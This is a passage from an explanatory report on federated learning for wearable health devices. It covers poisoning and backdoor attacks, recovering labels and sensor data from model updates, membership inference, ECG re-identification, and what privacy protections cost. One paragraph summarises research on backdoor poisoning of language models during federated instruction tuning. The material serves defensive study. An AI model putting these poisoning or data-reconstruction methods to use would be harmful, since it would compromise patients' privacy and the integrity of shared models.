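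EdgeCase targets inputs that seldom appear in the training or test data. A medical equivalent might be a rare heart rhythm. Few honest patients would have examples that could correct the model, and the error would barely change its score on a test set with few such recordings. If this explains the result on hospital records, the attacks that still work under realistic conditions could be the ones that threaten unusual patients most.

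Some attacks may have failed because of how Chen and colleagues set up the test. The Replace attack normally works by enlarging the malicious update so that it dominates the average, but they rule out enlarged updates as too conspicuous. They also leave out details such as the trigger patterns and the share of each attacker's data that was poisoned, so it is hard to tell whether a failed attack was weak or badly tuned. They name random selection as one cause of the weaker results, but the two settings they describe differ only in data, devices and connections, so it is impossible to tell from the comparison how much random selection contributed.

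Lian and colleagues used 875 training runs on images to separate the effect of splitting a trigger among attackers from the effect of having more attackers. Earlier studies had compared four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, against one attacker with the whole trigger, and credited the better result to the splitting. Lian and colleagues also tested several attackers who all used the whole trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setup. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers made much less difference when both versions were tuned equally. These findings support the complaint that published results overstate the advantage of clever attacks, but they also suggest that an attacker who gains control of many clients at once doesn't need a clever attack.

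Chen and colleagues' software includes untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse at everything, but their paper leaves out the incomplete results. Their evidence that researchers overstate poisoning therefore covers only backdoors. *XFED* (2026) tested an untargeted attack with 10,000 clients, 1% of which the server picked at random each round. The damage grew with the share of malicious clients until the model was nearly unusable. In a separate test that resembled a federation of institutions, FLTrust, which relies on trusted data at the server, was the only defence that withstood the attack at every share of malicious clients.

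### The earlier case for large phone networks

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument about untargeted attacks in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They point out that earlier studies assumed an attacker who controlled 20% to 50% of the clients. Google, where two of the four authors worked, uses federated learning in its phone keyboard. The keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach even 25%.

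They propose much lower limits of 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only falsify data and 0.01% for one who breaks into phones and writes the updates. The second attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, rent access to hacked ones, or compromise a popular app. These limits come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of compromised phones.

In a handwriting test with 34,000 simulated clients and a server that used plain averaging, false data from 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and manipulated updates from 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. (The second loss is given as only about 2 percentage points in a later passage of the paper.) When the server limited the size of each update, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, even with 1% of clients malicious. Limiting the number of examples each client can contribute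 also worked well against false data, and would stop phone A from gaining influence by claiming 9,100 heartbeats.

The results for plain averaging are less reassuring than they look, because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. The model could have reached that accuracy and become useless later. They say that a single attacker who controls an update can stop all further learning once the server picks them. About three clients (0.01%) were attackers in this test, and the server picked 50 clients in each of 500 rounds, so the chance of picking at least one attacker during training was about 89%. An organiser could return to an earlier version of the model, but would need trustworthy test data to recognise a good one.

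Few platforms offer the stronger defences. Chen and colleagues list 14 software platforms for federated learning, and only three include a robust aggregation rule. These are IBM's platform, Alibaba's platform and Flower, which the Cardio-FL heart prototype uses. The list doesn't show how many organisers switch these rules on or add their own to a platform that lacks one. Chen and colleagues attribute the low uptake to complexity, computing demands and the extra infrastructure that some defences need.

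### Why small medical studies differ

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider institutions separately. A federation of up to 100 banks or hospitals uses every client in every round, so random client selection offers no protection. They argue that contracts and professional IT staff make a break-in unlikely, and found that false data from a few users had no effect on a simulated federation of 50 institutions. A study that trains on 100 patients' phones fits neither case, because it may be small enough to use every phone in every round, but its phones and sensors are consumer devices that no hospital IT department maintains.

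Many research federations are smaller still. *Pod-wise Multimodal Federated Learning for Heterogeneous IoT* uses two wearable data sets with only 9 and 18 clients, fewer than the 20 that its server would select per round. *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026) describes training on six small computers, five of which returned updates. Each held recordings from four or five people. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) linked two hospitals to help plan radiotherapy for children. If both hospitals had equal weight, a compromised one would supply half of the average.

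*Zero-Trust Federated Learning for Connected Aftermarket Devices* (2026) simulates 12 equipment vendors training a model to detect intrusions, with two thirds of them taking part in each round. With plain averaging, the share of intrusions the model caught fell from about 90% to 61% when 20% of the selected clients were malicious. The researchers deliberately placed the attackers in the selected group, which is the kind of assumption that Chen and colleagues criticise, but it is correct for a study where every client always takes part. The data were synthetic and unrelated to health.

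The number of attackers matters less than the data they hold. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an attack in which malicious clients tried to make an image model misclassify circles. The attack had no effect when half of the clients, with half of the total weight, were malicious. In another run, three malicious clients who held 64.3% of the circle images raised the error rate from a background of 0.6% to 12.6%. If a clinic gave the same heart monitor to all its patients with a rare rhythm, a flaw in that monitor could affect most of the study's data on that rhythm but few of its phones.

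Small studies have the advantage that fake clients are harder to enrol, because staff often recruit patients in person. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates the cost of a fake client at $1 and a compromised one at $100. With 3,400 honest clients and a limit on the size of updates, 1,458 fake clients lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points at a cost of $1,458. That would be a cheap attack on an app that lets anyone enrol, but it would be hard to get that many fake patients into a hospital study.

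### When many devices share one flaw

Shejwalkar and colleagues base their low limits on the assumption that an attacker pays for each phone. They accept that someone who compromised a popular app could gain control of many phones at once. They also say that an insider at the app's maker could plausibly reach 10% of clients or more, but would probably control the server as well. A flaw in a widely used sensor is another way to gain control of many clients with little more effort than compromising one.

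In a hypothetical study of 100 devices, 30 share a flaw and an attacker exploits it on all of them. If the server picks 10 devices at random per round, 97.7% of rounds include at least one affected device, and the average round has three. Four or more appear in 34.6% of rounds. Six or more, a majority, appear in about 4%, or roughly 19 rounds out of 500. In those rounds the attacker could control the result of a median or similar rule, even though 70% of the study's devices are sound. Using all 100 devices in every round would keep the affected share at 30%, but if the study had issued the same flawed monitor to everyone, the share would be 100%.

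There is good evidence that medical devices share flaws on this scale. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed scans of more than 200,000 hospital infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids. The Hacker News (2022) reports that the pumps came from seven manufacturers and that 52.11% were susceptible to the same two vulnerabilities. According to MedTech Dive, both had been public since 2019. However, these pumps are not wearables, and the scans found known flaws, not break-ins.

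There is no public record of anyone using a shared flaw to poison a federated health model. An attacker using a Bluetooth flaw would have to visit 30 homes to reach a device in each, so the illustration better fits a hospital ward, or a flaw reachable over the internet, such as one in the phone app or the maker's update system.

A shared flaw could also outlast an entire training run. At three rounds a day, 500 rounds take about 167 days, while Medtronic needed more than nine months to finish updating its bedside heart monitor.

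The closest experiment to a shared sensor flaw involves language models. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, simulated 10 honest clients that unknowingly trained on poisoned text from outside sources, which resembles honest phones receiving false readings from an impostor. With 10% of the total training data poisoned, the backdoor worked 93% to 99.5% of the time and the models' ordinary accuracy barely changed. The backdoor still worked more than 70% of the time when 2% of every client's data was poisoned.

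The backdoor's success depended heavily on how many clients were affected. With 10% of each affected client's data poisoned, it worked less than 1% of the time when one client was affected and more than 60% of the time when four were. Krum and another filter kept the success rate near zero when fewer than half of the clients were affected, but every defence did badly once most clients were. If sensor data behaved the same way, a filter like Krum might cope with 30 affected devices out of 100 but fail in a study that gave everyone the same flawed monitor. However, the clients in this test held similar data, and differences between real patients could make the poison either harder to filter or less consistent.

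### A test that could settle the dispute

Existing studies are hard to compare. Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) complain in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that studies use different data sets, attacks and measures, which makes it hard to judge what the results mean in practice. Researchers could test the competing claims directly on a federation of, say, 100 people wearing several models of real heart monitor, with each person's phone as a client.

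The researchers would feed false readings to the same number of phones in two versions of the experiment, choosing phones at random in one and only those of people who own a particular monitor model in the other. Following Lian and colleagues' definition of an attacker's budget, they would also keep the number of malicious updates, the number of false examples behind them, and their total weight in the average equal. Any remaining difference would come from the affected people having a product in common, for example because a clinic prescribes that model for one condition.

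Each version would need runs with 10 phones picked per round and with all 100, with and without a robust aggregation rule, and with 1, 5, 10 and 30 affected phones. Chen and colleagues' measures would show whether the damage lasts and whether the organiser could notice it. The test should also report errors separately for patients with rare rhythms, and continue for at least 100 rounds after the false readings stop to find out whether the model recovers once the monitors are repaired.

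If 30 affected phones did little harm even with full participation and plain averaging, there would be much less reason to worry about shared flaws. If they did serious harm that a simple limit on updates prevented, organisers would mainly need to switch that limit on. If the harm persisted under robust aggregation rules, the danger for a given study would depend on how many of its devices one attacker could reach. Simulations cannot determine that number, so the organiser would need to list participants' sensor models and firmware versions and test whether anyone can exploit their flaws remotely.

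## Experiments that recover patient information from model updates

Each update a phone sends depends on its owner's private data, and whoever receives the update can study it. Researchers have been reconstructing training data from updates since at least 2017. *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* stresses that raw physiological signals never leave the device, but that alone does not rule out such reconstruction.

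The patient information an attacker can recover depends on what they have access to. The server receives the phones' updates, every participant receives the shared model, and anyone can download the ECG recordings that hospitals have released for research. An attack that works on released recordings may fail on updates, so each needs its own evidence.

### Reading labels from the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each class and adds an adjustable number to it, called the bias. As with the flipped labels, each training example gives the score for class $c$ a gradient of $p_c - y_c$, the predicted probability minus the true label. The bias has the same gradient, because raising it by some amount raises the score by exactly that amount. Averaged over a batch of $N$ examples, this gives

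$$g_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_{i,c} - y_{i,c}\right) = \bar{p}_c - \frac{n_c}{N}$$

where $\bar{p}_c$ is the average probability the model gives to class $c$ and $n_c$ is the number of examples with that label. Anyone who knows $g_c$, $N$ and $\bar{p}_c$ can therefore calculate the count:

$$n_c = N\left(\bar{p}_c - g_c\right)$$

In this example, a phone trains on ten movement samples, seven of walking and three of sitting. An untrained model gives each of three activities a probability of about one third. The table also shows a trained model that gives 0.9 to the correct activity and 0.05 to each of the others.

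| Activity | Samples | Bias gradient, untrained model | Bias gradient, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 7 | −0.37 | −0.055 |
| Sitting | 3 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Climbing stairs | 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

With the untrained model, the server recovers the wearer's activities without seeing any sensor data. It calculates 10 × (0.33 + 0.37) = 7 samples of walking, 10 × (0.33 − 0.03) = 3 of sitting and 10 × (0.33 − 0.33) = 0 of climbing stairs.

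The number of samples of each activity is harder to estimate from a trained model. If the server still assumed a probability of one third for each activity, it would get useless counts of 3.9, 3.3 and 2.8 samples. It would need a better estimate of the average probabilities, perhaps from running similar data through the model. A negative gradient still proves that an activity is in the batch, because an average probability can't be negative. Sitting is in the batch despite its positive gradient, so a positive gradient doesn't prove that an activity is absent.

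The attack works only if the phone trains a classifier on labelled data. In the Cardio-FL heart prototype, the phone has no labels and keeps the classifier fixed, so its updates contain no classifier gradients. A phone that trained on labels such as "atrial fibrillation" would reveal something much more sensitive than that the user was sitting.

### Label attacks on movement data

Bock, Hopp and colleagues (2025), in *Label Leakage in Federated Inertial-based Human Activity Recognition*, tested five published attacks that recover labels from model updates, using two collections of motion recordings. In WEAR, 18 people did 18 sports activities outdoors with sensors on their arms and legs. In Wetlab, 22 people extracted DNA from onions and tomatoes while wearing a sensor on one wrist. The researchers assumed that the server's operator follows the rules of training but studies the updates, and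 knows the model and the batch size.

Three of the attacks use the bias gradients. LLBG assumes that each label lowers its class's gradient by $1/N$, or 0.1 in the example above. It assigns a sample to the class with the lowest gradient, adds 0.1 to that gradient and repeats until it has assigned all ten samples. With the untrained model, it assigns four samples to walking, then alternates between walking and sitting, and ends with the correct counts of 7, 3 and 0. EBI works the same way but calculates its step from the negative gradients, and iLRG solves a set of linear equations. The other two, LLG and LLG*, use the gradients of the last layer's weights and did much worse.

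Each sample was one second of movement, and each batch contained 100 samples. The researchers always attacked a person whose data the model had not yet seen. They measured the share of labels recovered for each activity, then averaged those shares so that rare activities counted as much as common ones. The table gives the average for the three bias attacks.

| Order of samples | WEAR, untrained | WEAR, trained | Wetlab, untrained | Wetlab, trained |
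|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 48.5% | 71.2% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| Balanced between activities | 70.1% | 71.0% | 68.3% | 65.9% |
| In order of time | 98.6% | 80.7% | 81.7% | 70.8% |

Results varied widely around these averages. On shuffled WEAR data, iLRG recovered about 97% with an untrained model. With a trained model and WEAR data in time order, LLBG and EBI recovered more than 90%. The paper's abstract reports rates well above 90% on both datasets for trained models, but its class-averaged results show this only for WEAR.

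Recordings in time order leak more because people usually continue one activity for a while. The one-second samples overlapped by half, so a batch of 100 covered only about 50 seconds, often with a single activity. If all ten samples in the earlier example were walking, the trained model's gradients would be −0.1 for walking and 0.05 for each other activity, so the signs alone would identify the activity. EBI would set its step to 0.1/10 = 0.01, take ten steps and assign every sample to walking. WEAR contains fewer changes of activity than Wetlab, which probably explains why it leaked more.

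A heart monitor could have the same problem, since a stretch of ECG may contain dozens of normal beats in a row or a long episode of an irregular rhythm. Bock and colleagues recommend that a device wait until it has collected varied data and then shuffle them. They also suggest leaving out the model's bias terms, which the three best attacks rely on.

Training for several steps before sending an update gave little protection. With untrained models, LLBG and EBI did about as well as before. Their performance fell more with trained models, especially when each client used 500 samples, but the researchers still judged the risk similar.

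The experiments also tested random noise and clipping, which shrinks a gradient that exceeds a set length. Clipping alone did little because it multiplies every part of the gradient by the same number, leaving the signs and proportions unchanged. For example, −0.37 might become −0.07 and 0.33 become 0.07. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 made the counts less accurate, but LLBG and EBI still recovered over 60% of labels from trained models when the samples were in time order. Combining clipping and noise worked best, probably because the same noise can easily reverse the sign of a value that clipping has reduced to 0.07.

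Bock and colleagues report that, even with both defences, the attacks correctly identified whether an activity was present more than 50% of the time, and up to 80% on Wetlab. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the measure also counts activities correctly marked as absent. If a batch contained one of ten possible activities, an attacker who named a single wrong one would still be right about eight of the ten and score 80%.

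### Rebuilding the recording

Updates can also reveal the sensor data. In a fully connected first layer, every neuron receives every input. If $x$ is the input and $\delta$ is one neuron's error signal, the gradient of that neuron's bias is $\delta$ and the gradient of its weights is $\delta x$. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$ exactly. For example, if the input is a heart rate of 70 and a beat interval of 0.86 seconds, and $\delta$ is 0.2, the phone sends weight gradients of 14 and 0.172 and a bias gradient of 0.2. The server can then recover both inputs by computing 14/0.2 = 70 and 0.172/0.2 = 0.86.

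This works for a single example, but with a larger batch the division gives a weighted mixture of all the inputs that activated the neuron. Most attacks therefore search for the data instead. The attacker starts with a guess, computes the update it would produce, and adjusts the guess to bring that update closer to the real one.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, used a search of this kind to reconstruct detailed images, even from trained networks. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) later reported that such attacks worked only on batches of up to 100 examples, and that Geiping and colleagues' attack relied on two strong assumptions. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales values using each batch's average and spread. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make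 Federated Learning Unsafe?*, showed that earlier attacks were impractical when clients updated these statistics during training, but then built one that worked in that setting. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) found that three object-detection networks resisted inversion in their normal training mode.

All of these studies used images. Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TS-Inverse*, adapted the search to models that forecast a series of measurements, where the attacker has to recover both the past readings and the future ones that the model learns to predict. The attack minimises

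$$\lVert \nabla\tilde{W} - \nabla W \rVert_1 + \lambda_P L_{\text{period}} + \lambda_T L_{\text{trend}} + \lambda_Q L_{\text{bounds}}$$

Here $\nabla W$ is the real gradient, $\nabla\tilde{W}$ is the gradient from the guess, and the first term adds up the differences between them. The other terms penalise a guess that doesn't repeat at the expected interval, strays from a straight trend, or leaves a plausible range. The $\lambda$ values weight each penalty. A separate network, trained on data similar to the victim's, predicts the range from the gradient.

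Meijer and colleagues tested an attack on three collections of electricity readings and one of air-quality readings, measuring error on a scale from 0 (exact) to 2. When the client trained on one example, the attack recovered the past readings almost perfectly from two simple networks. On London electricity meters, the error for one of these networks was 0.00008, compared with 0.027 for the best earlier attack. The error rose to 0.19 with a more complex network that randomly switches off some neurons during training.

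Larger batches were harder to reconstruct. With four examples and the more complex network, the error on one electricity dataset was 0.52 without the extra penalties and 0.12 with the best combination. An error of 0.12 is equivalent to every reconstructed reading being 13% too high. On the London meter data, adding a single penalty brought the error no lower than 0.47, equivalent to readings about 60% too high.

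Attacks on networks built from gated recurrent units, which selectively discard earlier readings, mostly recovered only the general trend. Adding noise to the gradients of a simple network raised the TS-Inverse attack's error from almost zero to 0.59, but an older attack that learns from noisy gradients had an error of only 0.22. Testing a defence only against the newest attack could therefore make the defence look stronger than it is.

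A steady heartbeat repeats, so the penalty for irregular guesses might help an attacker reconstruct it. The same penalty could smooth away an early beat, which may be the most revealing part of the recording. An ECG also has many more values than the series in these tests. Ten seconds at 250 readings per second produce 2,500 values, whereas a day of electricity readings had 48 or 96.

### A server that changes the model

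The attacks so far use updates from properly run training. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a server that instead sends clients a model designed to expose their data. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. The neurons therefore all compute the same score for a record, but each activates only if the score exceeds its own threshold.

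Suppose a phone holds three records with scores of 2, 5 and 9. A neuron with a threshold of 1 responds to all three, and a neuron with a threshold of 4 responds only to the last two. After some rescaling, the server subtracts one neuron's gradient from the other's, and everything cancels except the contribution of the first record:

$$s = \beta x$$

The server gets $\beta$ by subtracting the bias gradients in the same way, and $x = s/\beta$ is the complete record.

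The attacker controlling the server doesn't know the scores, so can't tell at first whether one record or several lie between two thresholds. In the next round, the attacker divides the interval more finely and changes the model's final weights, which changes the proportions in which any records that still share an interval mix. The attacker can rebuild the earlier mixture from the new results if each new interval contains only one record, but almost certainly can't if two records still share an interval. This test shows the attacker which reconstructions are correct, which is valuable for tables of numbers because nobody can spot a false record by eye.

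Diana and colleagues tested the attack on census incomes, house prices, small photographs and phone-motion data from 30 people. It recovered all of one client's 2,048 census records in 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth. An earlier attack needed 20 rounds under the most favourable setting. Because of rounding errors, neither attack recovered all the motion data.

Those tests used one training step on all of a client's data. In another test with 1,024 census records and repeated local training, the new attack recovered about 260 to 860 records, depending on the batch size and number of passes. It also produced false records, usually fewer than a fifth of the total.

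The phone-motion test is the closest to wearables, but each record was a list of 561 features calculated from the signal, so the attack did not recover the signal itself. Cardio-FL also trains on features, with 68 numbers per heartbeat. A network with Cardio-FL's 5,575 weights could have at most 80 neurons in a fully connected first layer, compared with 1,000 in these tests. A server could therefore try far fewer thresholds per round and would probably need more rounds. The attack assumes that phones accept whatever weights they receive. Diana and colleagues leave other network designs and tests against privacy protections to future work.

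No one appears to have published a reconstruction of an ECG, brain-wave or optical pulse waveform from a federated update. The nearest result concerns the intermediate values that a device sends in split learning. *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models* (2020) plotted these values for five types of heartbeat after two layers, and some closely resembled the original ECG without any reconstruction. The mathematics of reconstructing data from updates doesn't depend on what the data measure, but heart signals may still be harder to recover in practice. It is also possible that few people have tried.

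### Listening in on updates

An eavesdropper on the traffic between a phone and the server can try the same attacks as an honest but curious server. If the phone sends weights instead of a gradient, the eavesdropper can subtract them from the model the server sent and divide the difference by the learning rate to get the gradient. *Differential Privacy* (2025) points out that an accurate estimate of the learning rate is enough. If the estimate were twice the real rate, the gradients would come out half their true size. The counts of each activity would then be wrong, but the gradients' signs would still show that some activities were present.

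The eavesdropper may also learn which internet connection the update came from, and so whose household it describes. They can't change the model to make updates reveal more patient data unless they can alter messages as well as read them. An ordinary encrypted connection that checks the server's identity prevents them from reading or altering messages. Without one, secure aggregation would still hide the individual updates, but an eavesdropper could read the shared model. For someone nearby, intercepting an unencrypted sensor's radio signal is even easier, because the signal contains the readings themselves.

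### Finding out who took part

Membership inference usually relies on a model working better on data it was trained on. *Private Data Leakage in Federated Human Activity Recognition for Wearable Healthcare Devices* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses differences in how people move. A model just trained on one person's device tends to make more confident predictions about that person's movements than about anyone else's.

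In the tests, the server chose a target, made sure the target's device took part in the first round and saved each model the device returned. It ran movement data from the target and other people through these models, and trained a separate program to recognise the target from the confidence of the predictions. The tests used five public datasets with between 8 and 36 people each, including one with volunteers aged 70 to 95. After several rounds, the program was correct about 66% to 92% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

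Limiting the size of the weights and randomly switching off neurons, two common ways to stop a model memorising its data, didn't reliably reduce the attack's accuracy. In one test, it rose from 83% to 92% when the researchers added both. This makes sense if the attack program recognises how a person moves rather than particular training examples.

The attack therefore shows whose device a recording came from, not whether the recording was used for training. Some of the target's test data may never have been in the training set. The server also needed labelled recordings of the target from the start, which limits the attack to people whose data have already leaked or appear in a public collection. Secure aggregation would block this form of the attack because the server would no longer see the target's own model.

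In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell who had contributed training data to an ECG encoder, a model that turns a stretch of ECG into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use. They trained encoders on five public ECG collections, without federated training, and attacked the finished models.

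In the strictest test, the attacker saw only one score for each ten-second stretch of ECG. In another, the attacker saw the embeddings and compared them with those of five known participants. The table gives the results for one type of encoder, SimCLR, with a threshold meant to misclassify only 1% of non-participants as participants. The numbers of people come from *ECG Unveiled* (Wang, Kanduri and colleagues, 2024), which used the same five collections.

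| ECG collection | People | Participants detected from scores | Participants detected from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brno quality database | 15 | 80% | 100% |
| Congestive heart failure | 15 | 25% | 100% |
| MIT-BIH Long-Term | 7 | 25% | 67% |
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 47 | 22% | 35% |
| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | 139 | 14% | 26% |

The perfect results are less alarming than they look, because the attacker may have recognised the recording device instead of the person. The people who had not taken part all came from other collections, with different equipment and sampling rates. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that revealing which hospital's patients trained a model is itself a privacy problem. The smallest collections also left only a handful of people for each test, far too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate.

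The results still matter for federated training because every client receives the shared model. If that model contains an encoder, a participant can run any ECG through it and read the embedding, even if the organiser uses secure aggregation and never offers embeddings as a service.

### Recognising people from released ECGs

An ECG can identify a person even with the name removed, because the shape of a heartbeat differs from person to person. *ECG Unveiled* measured the heights of the five main points of each beat and the times between them, then trained simple models on recordings from 223 people. The best model picked the right person 82% of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for guessing.

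This figure probably overstates the risk for a recording made on another day. The models trained on the first 80% of each person's recording and were tested on the remaining 20%, which came from the same 30- to 120-minute session and the same equipment. The test therefore did not cover changes over months, a new sensor or a different position on the chest. The five collections also used different equipment, which could help a model rule out most of the 223 people without comparing their heartbeats.

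The models also predicted gender with 76% accuracy and age group, out of six, with 67% accuracy, this time for people who weren't in their training data. About 63% of the participants were men, so always guessing "male" would be right about 63% of the time.

A 2025 study, *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, concerns the more practical danger of someone matching a recording to one in another collection. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can link records across data sets even after names are removed. This attack needs a recording, which federated training is supposed to keep on the phone. But someone who managed to reconstruct a clear heartbeat from an update might be able to match it to a named person in the same way.

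### What differential privacy guarantees

Clipping and noise amount to a mathematical guarantee only if the noise is large enough compared with the clipping limit. Let $M$ be a training procedure that includes random noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two data sets that differ in one person's data. The procedure satisfies $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

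$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that taking part hardly changes the probability of any result. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the probability can rise by at most 65%, plus $\delta$, a very small allowance for rare failures.

The definition of differential privacy directly limits membership inference. An attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of non-participants as participants can correctly identify at most about $e^{\varepsilon}$ × 1% of actual participants. This limit is 1.65% for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 20% for $\varepsilon = 3$. For $\varepsilon = 5$ it exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules out perfect detection.

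The guarantee also depends on whether "one person's data" means everything a person contributes or only one record. A guarantee for single heartbeats protects the wearer less as the recording gets longer. With $\delta = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ per heartbeat, an hour of 4,200 beats has a combined $\varepsilon$ of 42, which is too large to give the wearer meaningful protection. A federated health study therefore needs a guarantee that covers everything each person contributes.

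Measurements of how much differential privacy reduces accuracy on data from real wearables are hard to find. Bock and colleagues report that clipping and noise in the last layer didn't reduce the accuracy of trained activity models. However, they attacked single batches instead of running full federated training, set no $\varepsilon$ and left the other layers unprotected, so their result doesn't show how a formal privacy guarantee would affect accuracy. *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (2026) studies the tradeoff between privacy and usefulness for brain recordings, but in a clinical setting. Meijer and colleagues point out a related gap in energy forecasting, where studies of differential privacy had compared privacy settings and accuracy without testing any attacks.

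A calculation shows why the cost is likely to be high for small studies. Suppose each phone clips its update to a length of 1, and a trusted server adds random noise to the sum. A standard formula for the noise on each weight, valid for $\varepsilon$ below 1, is

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, this gives about 9.7. In a model the size of Cardio-FL's, with 5,575 weights, the noise has a length of about 9.7 × √5,575, or 724. The server then divides the sum by the number of phones, so with 100 phones, the noise in the average has a length of 7.2, while the average update can't be longer than 1. With 10,000 phones, the noise shrinks to 0.07.

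These figures cover one round, and the guarantee weakens with every further round. If the participants don't trust the server, each phone has to add at least this much noise itself, and the noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of phones. The average over 10,000 phones would then have noise of length 7.2, as much as the average over 100 phones with a trusted server.

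## What protective measures achieve and cost on low-power hardware

Differential privacy adds random noise, which reduces accuracy. Other protections, such as encryption and secure aggregation, mainly use energy, memory and radio time, which are scarce on a wearable. Whether a device can run these protections depends on how much of those resources ordinary training already uses.

### The cost of training without protection

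A model with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each takes up 3.2 million bits, or 400 kilobytes. If a small sensor's radio carries 100 kilobits per second, one update takes 32 seconds to send. Rounding each weight to 8 bits cuts this to 8 seconds but loses some precision. The sensor must also receive the current model at the start of each round, which roughly doubles the radio time.

Poor reception adds more time if the sensor resends lost packets. If the link loses a fraction $\epsilon$ of packets, Khan multiplies the expected number of transmissions by $1/(1-\epsilon)$, so losing half the packets would increase the 32 seconds to 64.

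Sending readings to a phone also takes radio time. A heart monitor that takes 250 readings per second at 16 bits each streams 4 kilobits per second, so one 400-kilobyte update is the same size as about 13 minutes of raw ECG. A full day of streaming comes to 43 megabytes, the same amount of data as receiving and returning the model 54 times. A monitor that trained for only a few rounds a day would use its radio far less than one that streamed everything, if its hardware could handle the training.

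In *BioTrain*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory training needs on a chip suited to wearables. They trained a network of 7,900 weights to tell from brain waves whether a person was moving their tongue or resting. Ordinary training on batches of eight recordings needed 5.4 megabytes, but the chip has only 1.5. The researchers cut this to 0.67 megabytes by processing one recording at a time and adding up the gradients before changing the weights. They also replaced batch normalisation, which needs the whole batch at once, with a version that works on each recording separately.

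A training session of 40 passes over 200 recordings takes about eight minutes and uses about 20 joules, so a 320 mAh battery could power 211 sessions. Training only the last layer used a fifth less energy, but accuracy for new users was 74.8% instead of 86.4%. The test personalised a separate model for each of five people, so the figures include no radio traffic.

Other chips use much more energy. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* (2026) reports a power-profiler measurement of about 0.07 watt-hours, or 250 joules, for a nine-minute run on 90 images. *Few-Shot Prototype Head Adaptation for On-Device ECG Personalization on PSoC 6* (2026) describes gradient training as demanding given a medical device's power and time limits. Its heart model has only 1,314 weights, and most of the network stays frozen on the chip.

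The radio can use more energy than the computing. In *RockNet*, Gräfe, Mager and colleagues (2025) divided one model among 20 chips, each with a Bluetooth Low Energy radio and 256 kilobytes of memory. Training took 5 to 7.6 hours and used 119 to 231 joules per chip. The radio drew 3.67 times as much power as computing, and in one test it accounted for 82% of the energy. The chips shared their raw data, so this design would suit several sensors on one patient but not a group of patients.

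In contrast, *Energy-Efficient Federated Learning with Relay-Assisted Aggregation in IIoT Networks* (2025) simulated a factory where the radio used 5% to 10% of the energy. Each update was 10 kilobits, and according to the paper, the radio could use most of the energy if updates were several megabits. An update for the 100,000-weight model would be 3.2 megabits.

Phones have far more energy available than smaller devices. *Moss* (2025) measured an average of 7,200 joules for a complete federated training run, or 10.8% of a phone's battery. Some competing methods needed up to 79,600 joules, which is more than a full charge.

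Energy figures are hard to compare because some are calculated instead of measured. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026) found five studies that calculated energy from equations. A calculation based only on the number of bits sent can miss much of the energy used. *On-Device Inference versus Wireless Streaming* (2025), which concerns heart patches, also counts the energy needed to maintain the Bluetooth connection and wake the processor.

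### How masks hide individual updates

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 3 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 2 for B and C. In each pair, one client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

| Client | True value | Masks | Value sent |
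|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +3 +4 | 12 |
| B | 7 | −3 +2 | 6 |
| C | 9 | −4 −2 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The server receives 12, 6 and 3, which still add up to 21 because each mask is added once and subtracted once. Real systems use much larger masks and let the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock, so a masked value looks random. Each pair of clients derives a shared secret, much as two devices do in Bluetooth's Secure Connections, and expands it into a separate mask for every weight.

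The total can still reveal a client's value. If A and B tell the server their values, it can calculate C's as 21 − 5 − 7 = 9. The protection therefore needs at least two honest clients, and even then the server learns the sum of their updates. In a study with only a few patients, that sum may reveal a lot.

### When a connection drops

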